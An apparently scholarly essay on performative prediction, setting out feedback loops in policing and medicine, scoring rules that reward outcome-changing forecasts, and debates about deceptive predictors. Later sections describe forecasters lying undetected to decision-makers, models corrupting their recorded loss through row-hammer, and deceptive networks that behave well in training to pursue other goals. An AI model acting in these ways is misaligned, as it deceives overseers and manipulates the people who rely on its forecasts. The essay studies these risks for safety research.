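*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour, which makes future visits there more likely. The urn holds a count of discovered crimes but no record of where the officers went.

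If two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in the first neighbourhood is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, rather than settling at 50%. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with 11%.

The team also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. They started the urn with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the area with the second most, and used estimates of drug use to set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Assigning patrols in proportion to these rates would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but over 1,000 runs, that area's share of the balls went to 100%. The same happened when they paired the first area with a randomly chosen one, where the correct share was 61.0%.

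Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose reports do not depend on patrols in this model. When the team gave reports and discoveries equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Their formula gives long-run shares of about 60% and 66% in the two comparisons. They optimistically assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

Ensign and colleagues found that the program can correct for this by discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If officers visit one area on 90% of days and another on 10%, the program discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% in the second. The share of days that add to the data is then 0.9 × 0.1 × the crime rate in the first area and 0.1 × 0.9 × the crime rate in the second, so the difference in patrols cancels out. In the simulations, the corrected urn appeared to settle on the true proportions.

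The results were less clear-cut for PredPol, a commercial policing program used by several American cities. The team simulated a year of its use, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 runs, the share of patrols fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct level. With the correction, it still fluctuated, but around the correct level. The extreme result, with every officer in one place, came only from the urn model. Neither experiment used records of patrols that had followed the software's advice.

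### Medical risk scores

Doctors often act on a forecast of harm to prevent it, so feedback in medicine can instead make the forecast wrong. Suppose that patients of a certain type have an 80% chance of an emergency hospital admission without treatment and a 30% chance with it. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%. The first model predicts 80% for these patients, so the doctors treat them, and only 30% are admitted. A new model trained on the resulting records predicts 30%. The doctors stop treating these patients, and the admission rate goes back to 80%.

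Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed loops like this one, but with treatment that increases smoothly with the score. They assume that the training data contain each patient's condition before treatment and the final outcome, but not what the doctors did in between. They prove that each type of patient then has exactly one self-consistent score. Repeated retraining converges to that score if the doctors respond weakly enough. But if, near that point, raising the score by one percentage point lowers the actual risk by a point or more, the scores end up swinging between two values. Even when the scores converge, the self-consistent score does not generally lead to the fewest admissions.

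One of their hypothetical examples closely resembles Byrnes's example about a stock. A risk score identifies a drug that makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take patients off it. The next model learns from prescriptions at the start of the year and admissions at the end, so its data include many people who were apparently on the drug and came to no harm. It will underestimate how dangerous the drug is.

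Liley and colleagues also constructed a case in which a better statistical method produces a worse model. The old model divided patients into two risk groups, and its scores were off by 0.124 on average. A new method, which let risk vary smoothly with two risk factors, was off by 0.056 when nobody intervened. When it was trained on patients whose doctors had already acted on the old scores, its average error rose to 0.197, because care changed abruptly at the old model's dividing line and the smoother model could not reproduce the jump. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might keep the old model, although the new method was better. Among other remedies, Liley and colleagues suggest that hospitals withhold the score for a random group of patients and train the next model on them.

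If doctors withhold treatment because a patient's forecast is poor, the forecast can fulfil itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such loops, gives the example of a patient with a high predicted risk of death. The clinical team provides supportive care instead of trying to save the patient's life, and the patient dies.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual tests of accuracy can miss this. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond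 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong people.

Suppose there are equal numbers of fast and slow tumours. When everyone got radiotherapy, 40% of patients with fast tumours and 60% of those with slow ones survived for six months. If patients with fast tumours then go untreated because of a model's forecasts, their survival drops to 20%. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the harm to patients with fast tumours has widened the gap in survival between the groups, which makes the model look more accurate. In numerical experiments with a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also found cases in which a model helped patients and its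 AUC fell.

Another common test is calibration, which checks whether about 40% of the patients with a score of 40% survive. The radiotherapy model fails this test after the hospital adopts it, since only 20% of those patients survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any originally calibrated model that changes outcomes will fail, including one that saves lives. Failing the test therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was good. Retraining would remove even this warning, because the new model would give patients with fast tumours a score of 20%. That score is correct as long as nobody treats them, and the hospital would have no reason to start treating them again.

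The proofs cover a simple case in which a hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. The team used no patient data. They recommend randomised trials that give only some caregivers access to the model and compare patients' outcomes. A later article that van Amsterdam co-wrote, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), calls such loops an under-recognised threat to clinical validity.

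### Harm without a goal in the model

The policing and medical results come from proofs and simulations, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. King and Mertens describe field evidence on forecasts made by people, from a well-known 1960s experiment in which researchers gave an intelligence test to all the children in an elementary school. The researchers picked about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that these children's scores promised remarkable progress. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others. Later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects. The experiment also involved only one round, and no model learned from the results.

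These loops can all arise even if the predictor has no goals. Ensign and colleagues modeled a runaway loop with an urn of balls. In the toy market, the forecast would still drift to 0.9 if the model were a running average in a spreadsheet. The forecasts affect the world only through the people who read them, and the model only has to fit the resulting data. A forecast of 0.9 also scores better than one of 0.5, because the event is more predictable, but the drift does not depend on this.

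Byrnes thinks undisclosed use is "probably dangerous" and almost certainly not what anyone wants, though he admits he could not immediately think of a catastrophe scenario that did not sound far-fetched. One commenter doubted that avoiding undisclosed use makes anyone safer, since it only stops people from ruining the model's accuracy. The radiotherapy example is a reason to reject that view, because there the model ranks patients more accurately after its use has harmed some of them. But the harm is limited to decisions that people base on the model's forecasts, and is much less severe than an AI takeover.

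Byrnes also expects undisclosed use of forecasts to be unusual in the kind of AGI he has in mind, because the planner normally does the acting and its actions are visible to the world-model. The problem would arise if engineers looked directly into the world-model and acted on what they found.

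## What the training rule rewards

The feedback loops in policing and medicine can arise without any reward for influence. A more worrying possibility is that training strengthens a forecast because of what the forecast causes. This can happen only if a forecast can change the outcome it is scored against and the training rule responds to the resulting improvement in score.

### Answers that are already settled

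Training can avoid rewarding influence on the world if the answer is fixed before the model guesses, as in postdiction. The model can then lower its loss only by guessing better, unless it tampers with the computer itself. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 this way, on text that people had probably written years before. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes argues that nearly all "predictive" learning, in both brains and machines, is postdiction.

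Byrnes's example of the rarer kind of learning involves a train due at 9:00. At 8:00 a passenger predicts that it will arrive early, and it arrives at 9:15. To learn from that forecast, the passenger would have to return to their 8:00 state of mind and work out what they should have thought then. Byrnes thinks people seldom manage this, and he cites hindsight bias as evidence. Somebody who opens a package expecting a book and finds a screwdriver learns in the ordinary way, because the brain compares what it expected with what it sees after light from the screwdriver has reached the eye.

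A model that learns only from outcomes that are already known can still become good at forecasting. For example, a shopper who drives out to buy bread and finds the store closed learns that both an immediate expectation and the plan for the whole trip were wrong. Byrnes expects many small corrections like this to improve long-range forecasts too.

The value function in Byrnes's AGI design lacks this protection, because training adjusts its rating of a situation only after the system has acted on that rating. Byrnes says that if the calculation had some hidden way of affecting events, training might reward it.

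In his stock example, the guesses drift despite postdiction. Training does not use the later prices to score the guess that moved them, so it never strengthens a guess for having moved the market.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, several characters argue about how a powerful forecasting machine will behave once people act on its answers. An intern says that many different forecasts might come true if the machine issued them, so it would somehow have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations, whereas a reinforcement learner would pursue reward strategically. The mathematician adds that the machine might end up with a self-fulfilling forecast, but it might also go in circles forever.

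In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argues that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He calls it "dualist" because its model of the world may include the machine itself, but only as an object with no special status. It cannot use its answer as an input while it is still working that answer out, because doing so would take something like time travel.

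Maxwell's analogy is a stock analyst who is about to write that a company is overvalued and will still be so in a month. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the forecast would be wrong. The analyst instead looks for a column c that stays true after people have read it, or w(c) = c, where w(c) is what happens once the column appears. An ordinary prediction program has no such check and would output the original column.

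In the comments, Lukas Finnveden objected that training would favour a machine that found self-fulfilling forecasts, because its forecasts would come true. Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, whereas Finnveden meant a machine that issues forecasts in the real world and learns from what happens next. Finnveden warned that the machine's engineers might not notice the difference. He was confident that an algorithm that tries things until something works would favour self-fulfilling forecasts, but he was less sure about gradient descent, which treats the data as constant when it computes the gradient.

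Demski added that a machine can end up making self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. Suppose somebody often does what the machine predicts. Its forecasts then make their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next forecasts make their behaviour more regular still.

### Two ways to lower the loss

Finnveden's remark about gradient descent has an exact mathematical form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write the average loss of a model in use as

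L(θ) = E over z drawn from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, z is one example, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it. D(θ) is the distribution of examples that arises when people use a model with those weights, and E means the average. In ordinary machine learning the distribution is a fixed D, so θ appears only once. Here it appears twice, and the product rule of calculus splits the gradient into two terms:

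∇L(θ) = Σ D(θ)(z) × ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) × ∇D(θ)(z).

The sums run over all possible examples. The direct term, on the left, measures how the loss would change if the forecasts changed and the data stayed the same. The indirect term measures how the loss would change if the data responded and the forecasts were scored as before.

Suppose a restaurant guide forecasts the probability that a new restaurant will survive its first year. Diners read the guide, so a restaurant with a forecast of p survives with probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The guide's loss is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where survival is 1 and closure is 0. At p = 0.6, the probability of survival is 0.56.

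- The direct term is 2(p − q), or 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. It is positive, so the loss falls if the forecast goes down toward the truth.
- The indirect term is 0.6 × (1 − 2p), or −0.12. It is negative, so the loss falls if the forecast goes up, because more diners then come and survival becomes easier to predict.
- The total is −0.04, so raising the forecast improves the score even though the forecast is already too high.

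Ordinary gradient descent follows only the direct term, because each step fits the model to examples already collected. Even if earlier forecasts helped produce those examples, the calculation doesn't account for that influence.

Other training rules do include the indirect term. A reinforcement learner that receives the realised score as its reward tries various forecasts and repeats those that scored well, whether they did so by predicting the outcome accurately or by changing it. Engineers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the best. If they test every checkpoint on the same past records, no checkpoint can gain by influencing outcomes. But if they put each one into use and compare the results, they may select a checkpoint because it made its own surroundings easier to predict.

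| Training rule | Direct term | Indirect term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on old records | Yes | No |
| Gradient descent on data that forecasts have affected | Yes | No |
| Choosing checkpoints by their scores on the same old records | Yes | No |
| Choosing checkpoints by their results in use | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on the realised score | Yes | Yes |

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody deliberately trained it through the indirect term. Economic competition between forecasting systems might select for this behavior, or engineers might develop powerful models by a method other than gradients. The model might contain a search that compares forecasts by their expected score. A model that learned only from historical data might also behave differently once it is in use and has information that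 its answers can affect events. The table does not cover these last two possibilities, which concern what the trained network computes.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues define two targets that training might reach. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that arise from its own use:

θ_PS minimises E over z drawn from D(θ_PS) of ℓ(z; θ).

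A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it gives rise to is lower than any other model's loss on the data that the other model would give rise to:

θ_PO minimises E over z drawn from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well, in hindsight, on the data one has induced, and optimality as a comparison with data that never came about. The direct term is zero at a stable point, so ordinary training can settle there. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and the data do not respond too sharply to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

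In one of the paper's examples, a model forecasts the toss of a biased coin, and the bias depends partly on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, a forecast of 0.5 + θ gives heads a probability of 0.7 + 0.2θ. A model that learned from tosses unaffected by forecasts would forecast 0.7, and heads would then come up 74% of the time. The stable forecast is 0.75, because issuing it makes the probability of heads exactly 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.833, even though heads then comes up only 76.7% of the time. Its Brier loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast, because it makes the coin more biased.

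Even ordinary retraining can end in a completely predictable world. Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in the comments on Maxwell's post. A machine predicts either A or B, with frequencies that match its past observations. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. When it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so retraining makes it predict B slightly more often, even though nothing rewards it for influencing the outcome. The predicted and observed frequencies match only when it predicts B 100% of the time. If each retraining used only new data, the machine would need about 390 rounds to go from predicting B 50% of the time to 99%.

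The toy market, in which observers buy a stock when the forecast reaches 0.5, shows what selection adds. With r = 0.4, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 are both stable. Their expected log loss is

−p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p),

which comes to 0.673 for the lower forecast and 0.500 for the higher one. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) Gradient descent has no preference between them, since the direct term is zero at both. Even a program that computed the indirect term would find it to be zero, because a small change in either forecast does not change what the observers do.

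Suppose that engineers run 20 copies of the model in 20 separate markets, and that ten settle at each forecast. If the engineers keep the ten with the lowest losses, every surviving copy forecasts 0.8. All 20 copies are perfectly calibrated, but the survivors have lower losses because their own forecasts made their markets easier to predict. The engineers may wrongly conclude that the survivors are better forecasters.

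Selection favours the more predictable state, which is sometimes the undisturbed one. If r is 0.2, the stable forecasts are 0.2 and 0.6, with losses of 0.500 and 0.673 respectively, so selection would favour the copies whose forecasts nobody acts on.

Some researchers regard the performative optimum as the proper goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have a much higher loss once deployed than the optimum, and they develop methods for minimising that loss directly. These methods make sense if the loss measures something the model's owners want to reduce, such as bad loans, but if it measures only forecasting error, they would train a model to make people predictable.

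### When a false forecast scores best

In the restaurant example, the expected Brier loss works out to

L(p) = 0.25 − 0.2 × (p − 0.5)².

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest loss, at 0.20 each. Both are wrong, because 20% of restaurants survive after a forecast of 0 and 80% survive after a forecast of 1. Ordinary retraining would move a forecast of 0.9 to 0.74, then to 0.644, and eventually towards 0.5. A rule that minimised the full loss would move it from 0.9 to 1.

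Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, which is supposed to make honesty the best policy. The guarantee comes from the fact that the expected loss has two parts:

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability q. If the forecast cannot affect q, the forecaster controls only the second part and does best by reporting p = q. In the restaurant example, a forecast of 1 raises the second part from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the first from 0.25 to 0.16, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

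*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is the normal case. For every strictly proper rule, there is a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Under log loss, which engineers use to train language models, the best restaurant forecast is less extreme but still not honest. The best-scoring forecasts are about 0.84 and 0.16, with true survival rates of about 70% and 30%.

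This changes Finnveden's conclusion about trial and error. An algorithm that tries things until something works will tend toward the best-scoring forecast, which in the restaurant example is not self-fulfilling.

Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the error when the outcome's probability depends linearly on the forecast. With two outcomes and the Brier loss, the error in the best-scoring forecast can reach 25 percentage points if a one-point rise in the forecast raises the true probability by half a point. The maximum falls when the influence is stronger, because the forecast comes closer to making itself true. They also generated random cases with five outcomes and solved 948 of them. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

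For forecasts with two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such rules penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the required accuracy rises. A model trained on such a rule might therefore be inaccurate over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

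An honest forecaster may still have to choose between forecasts. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The Brier loss is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so maximising the score does not favour the forecast that saves the bank. Repeated retraining would reach 10% from any starting point below 60%, and 90% from any above it. Oesterheld and colleagues think procedures like this retraining could be safer than maximising the score, because they lead to honest forecasts and do not pick among them to serve any goal.

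Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast above one half is therefore wrong because it leads officials to prevent the outbreak, and any lower forecast is wrong because they let it happen. This problem is avoided by forecasting the probability of an outbreak separately for each policy, giving 0% with distancing and 100% without. Both forecasts are correct whatever the officials do, because forecasts affect infections only through the choice of policy.

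Action-conditioned forecasts, the kind that planners use, restore a correct answer, but ordinary scoring can still reward a false one. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.562. The lie goes undiscovered because the decision-maker never tries the first action.

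Gradient descent on the recorded actions would not push a world-model toward this false prediction, because the direct term treats the choice of action as fixed. But engineers might select for it if they kept whichever world-model had been most accurate during use. As a remedy, Hudson proposes scoring several predictors against one another.

### Tampering with the computer

Even when the correct answer is already fixed, the computer that stores it is still vulnerable. "Row-hammer" is a real hardware weakness in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A predictor whose calculations happened to do this could, in principle, alter the recorded loss without improving its predictions.

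Byrnes argues that backpropagation gives some protection against a model learning to corrupt its own hardware. One commenter objected that if row-hammering improves the loss, the gradient will push the model toward it. Byrnes replied by distinguishing the nominal loss f(θ), which the program is supposed to compute from the weights, from the actual loss F(θ), which is the number that ends up in memory. The two normally agree, but they differ for any weights that make the program corrupt its own hardware. Backpropagation applies the rules of calculus to the intended operations, so it computes ∇f and not ∇F. The commenter accepted this.

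In a made-up case with a single weight w, the nominal loss is (w − 1)². But when w is between 3 and 4, the program flips bits, and the recorded loss is 4 − w. At w = 3.5, the nominal loss is 6.25 and the recorded loss is 0.5.

- Backpropagation computes the slope of (w − 1)², which is 5. It lowers w, and the tampering soon stops.
- Numerical differentiation nudges w, runs the program again and compares the recorded losses. It finds a slope of −1 and raises w, which makes the corruption worse.
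- Trial and error keeps w = 3.5 because the recorded loss is lower than at most other values it has tried.

Byrnes claims only that backpropagation is an improvement. Row-hammering could also corrupt the gradient calculation, but he sees no reason why that would preserve the tampering and then refine it. If a tampering strategy arises by chance, training is as likely to discard it as to keep it. The argument also covers only the gradient calculation. Engineers who choose among finished models by recorded loss are using F, so they could select a tampering model that backpropagation would never have built up step by step.

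### Experiments with selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether adding selection to ordinary training would make a learner exploit its influence. They call an incentive "hidden" if the behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as though it would not. They warn that a small change to the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive.

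The first test has a learner predict two random numbers that are both zero on average. If predictions didn't affect the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the second.

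A small step toward this strategy brings no benefit. A prediction of 0.3, for example, adds 0.09 to the error and leaves the other number as variable as before. The loss rises until the prediction passes 0.5 and only then drops, so by Byrnes's definition there is no training pressure toward the strategy. Plain gradient descent passed the test, almost always predicting close to zero.

The team then added population-based training, in which several learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations often failed the test. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner that already predicts above 0.5, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds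 of selection.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The agent receives the following rewards.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only the current round's reward, so it should defect. The basic algorithm did so without selection, but agents trained with population-based training often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward to improve their future situation.

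Longer selection periods explain only part of this, because some agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step. The team suspected that selection also favored cooperation because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step, so cooperation tends to go with high rewards even though it does not cause them in the same step.

In three of five runs using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward for each action, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even without any selection. The agent could not see its previous move and mostly repeated it, so it mostly received a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. A learner set to ignore future rewards can therefore still act in ways that increase them.

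Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They make one copy of the environment for each learner and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner makes its surroundings more predictable, the competitor that moves in next gets the benefit, so the learner gains no advantage in selection. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

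The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation. A news site predicts which type of article each visitor will click on and puts that type at the top of the page. Visitors become more interested in the topic they see there, and they use the site more or less often depending on how much they like it. With population-based training, the site's predictions became accurate sooner, but its visitors' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of visitors changed faster too, and typically only one type of visitor was left after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate.

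Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the influence on visitors into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong that influence is on real sites. But it shows that selection can increase the influence without any change in what the designers measure. The learners were tiny, and the recommender had only one layer.

### Language models

After training a language model on existing text, companies often train it further on human ratings, and the argument from timing doesn't apply to this second stage. Krueger and colleagues note that a system can raise its ratings by changing people's preferences as well as by satisfying the ones they already have.

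Researchers also train language models to forecast. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports that models forecast better after training with self-play and the outcomes of real events, without human forecasts to imitate. Those events had already been resolved, so the method is a form of postdiction and does not test what happens when forecasts can alter outcomes.

To test this theory, researchers could publish a model's forecasts to people who can act on them, then compare training by gradient descent on the outcomes with training by reinforcement learning on the scores the forecasts actually receive. Such experiments from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. If the theory is right, the model trained by reinforcement learning should drift toward forecasts that make people easier to predict, even where those forecasts are less accurate.

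## Search, goals and simulated agents inside the predictor

A predictor could have a goal even if its training rule never rewards influencing the world. Nobody chooses the calculations a trained network uses to make predictions, and some of them might amount to a search for the best way to bring about a result. The danger depends on whether that result is a better prediction or a change in the world outside the computer.

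### Two kinds of processing

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of consequence that a step in a calculation can have. Within-universe consequences stay inside the intended algorithm, as when one number becomes the input to the next operation. They would be the same if the program ran on encrypted data in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Fourth-wall-breaking consequences pass through the outside world. (In the theatre, the fourth wall is the imaginary one between the actors and the audience.)

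One commenter objected that every step of an algorithm has consequences outside it. Byrnes agreed, but distinguished steps that merely have such consequences from steps whose consequences help to explain why they happen. A butterfly flapping its wings in Mexico may cause a tornado in Kansas three months later, but the tornado does not explain why the butterfly flapped its wings. Byrnes calls processing "within-universe" if no operation is more or less likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm, and "fourth-wall-breaking" otherwise.

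An effect can count as "anticipated" without an explicit forecast, as his example of a robot that learns by trial and error shows. The robot makes a random movement and gets a reward, so it becomes more likely to repeat the movement. When it does, it moves partly because of the movement's effect on the world. This is fourth-wall-breaking processing, even though the robot may have no world-model. A simulated robot with the same learning algorithm does only within-universe processing, because its surroundings and its reward are part of the program.

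Byrnes also imagines a predictor that has to predict its own activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. Engineers record the activations while it processes one video frame, and it must then predict them along with the next frame. The predictor could make that task easier by keeping its current activations simple. If any operation happened for that reason, the processing would be fourth-wall-breaking. But the predictor could also predict its activations like any other data, with no operation aimed at controlling them. It would then be self-aware in a sense and still do only within-universe processing. Byrnes had based his 2019 oracle proposal on a lack of self-awareness, and he now calls his use of that term his "first and biggest mistake".

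Whether a network does only within-universe processing depends on the reasons for its internal operations, so two networks could give identical answers and still differ in this respect. If running a model takes a billion low-level instructions, the model does only within-universe processing if that is true of every one of them.

### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimization" for cases in which a learned model is itself an optimizer. Byrnes expects this to happen in predictors, because searching is a good way to guess. For example, a model filling in a missing word in a recipe might try reading the text as a recipe for bread and then as one for cake, check which reading fits the surrounding words better, and answer accordingly. Byrnes thinks GPT models already search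 in roughly this sense, and he expects engineers to deliberately build such searches into future world-models.

The search might use a poor criterion, such as always favouring the more common type of recipe, and so predict badly when the recipe is unusual. Byrnes considers this a capability problem rather than a safety problem, since the model would make bad predictions only until gradient descent fixed the criterion. A bad forecast can still do damage if a planner acts on it, like the forecast that led a robot to break its own arm. But nothing in the predictor would be aiming to cause the damage, and better forecasts would prevent it.

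In reinforcement learning, planning ahead in the real world often brings more reward, so if the network contains even a crude planner, gradient descent will probably improve it. Real-world plans don't improve the score of a predictor tested on text that already exists. Byrnes therefore thinks ruling out fourth-wall-breaking processing is more promising than ruling out internal search, which training rewards and which makes AI more capable.

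### The dispute with Hubinger

Byrnes defended a two-step argument in the comments. The first step, which he called a low-confidence hunch, is that the right kind of predictive training leads to a model that does only within-universe processing. The second, of which he was much more confident, is that such a model is not dangerous. He argued that, short of a freak accident, it will not steal computing resources or stop anyone from switching it off, because none of its operations happen for the sake of such effects.

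Hubinger replied that a model could be deceptive, meaning that it performs well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Such a model might arise because it is the simplest solution to the training task. Hubinger suggested that this explanation doesn't involve real-world consequences, so the model might count as within-universe and still do great harm.

Byrnes answered that a fact about a network can have two true explanations. Suppose weight number 9,876 is 1.2345. One explanation is that the best-scoring model happens to have that value. Another might be that the weight is part of a strategy for corrupting the computer's memory, and would have a different value if the chips weren't vulnerable to it. If the second explanation is true, the processing is fourth-wall-breaking, even if the first is true too. Hubinger accepted this, which left only the first step in dispute.

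Byrnes argued for the first step on the grounds that training does not push a predictor toward fourth-wall-breaking processing. He admitted that a deceptive model would score well if it somehow appeared fully formed, but thought gradient descent was unlikely to build one. Hubinger answered that simplicity could favour such a model even if training never rewarded its goal.

Byrnes found this plausible for robots trained by reinforcement learning. A robot that manufactures widgets may have to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so it needs to plan in the real world. Its intended goal could be much more complicated than a goal such as making all its camera's pixels white. A robot with the simpler goal might still make widgets during training, because doing so would help it reach that goal later.

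To state the argument in terms of program length, let W be the length of the part that models the world, P the length of a real-world planner and G the length of a goal.

| System | Intended version | Deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | W + P + G (widgets) | W + P + G (white pixels) |
| Predictor | W | W + P + G (white pixels) |

The robot needs a world-model and a planner whichever goal it has, so the version with the shorter goal is simpler. The predictor can leave out the planner and the goal. Byrnes therefore expects a predictor without real-world planning to be simpler than a deceptive one and just as accurate.

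The central question is whether P adds anything. A good predictor already builds models and may search among strategies, and those skills might be enough to produce real-world planning. Byrnes raised this objection, and Hubinger confirmed that he had basically the same one. Byrnes thought he disagreed with it but said he was not very certain.

Even if P is zero, W + G is longer than W. Hubinger's argument is strongest if the predictor needs some goal to guide its search anyway. We would then be comparing a goal such as "find the most likely word" with a goal about the outside world, and the first is also very simple.

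Another commenter pointed out that a good text predictor has to understand security exploits and essays on AI safety, so it will know that computations can affect the world. Byrnes agreed that it could learn this about other programs. He suspects that treating its own processing steps as part of the physical world would take a separate leap, which nothing in gradient descent encourages. He admits that people can make a similar leap, since some who believe the universe is a simulation presumably try to influence whoever runs it. But the leap is easier for people because they already choose actions for their consequences.

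### Could a deceptive predictor survive training?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Imitation here means predicting what a person would do, so much of their reasoning applies to other predictors. They reject one of the six, the argument about deception, for a reason that does not depend on the length of a planner.

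To score well in training, a deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. The deceptive part only has to approve the answer every time, which Cohen and Hutter point out takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace the deceptive part with something that always approves, or use its weights for something more useful. The deceptive part cannot easily prevent this, because it can only really choose whether to approve the answer, which gives it almost no control over how gradient descent changes thousands or millions of weights.

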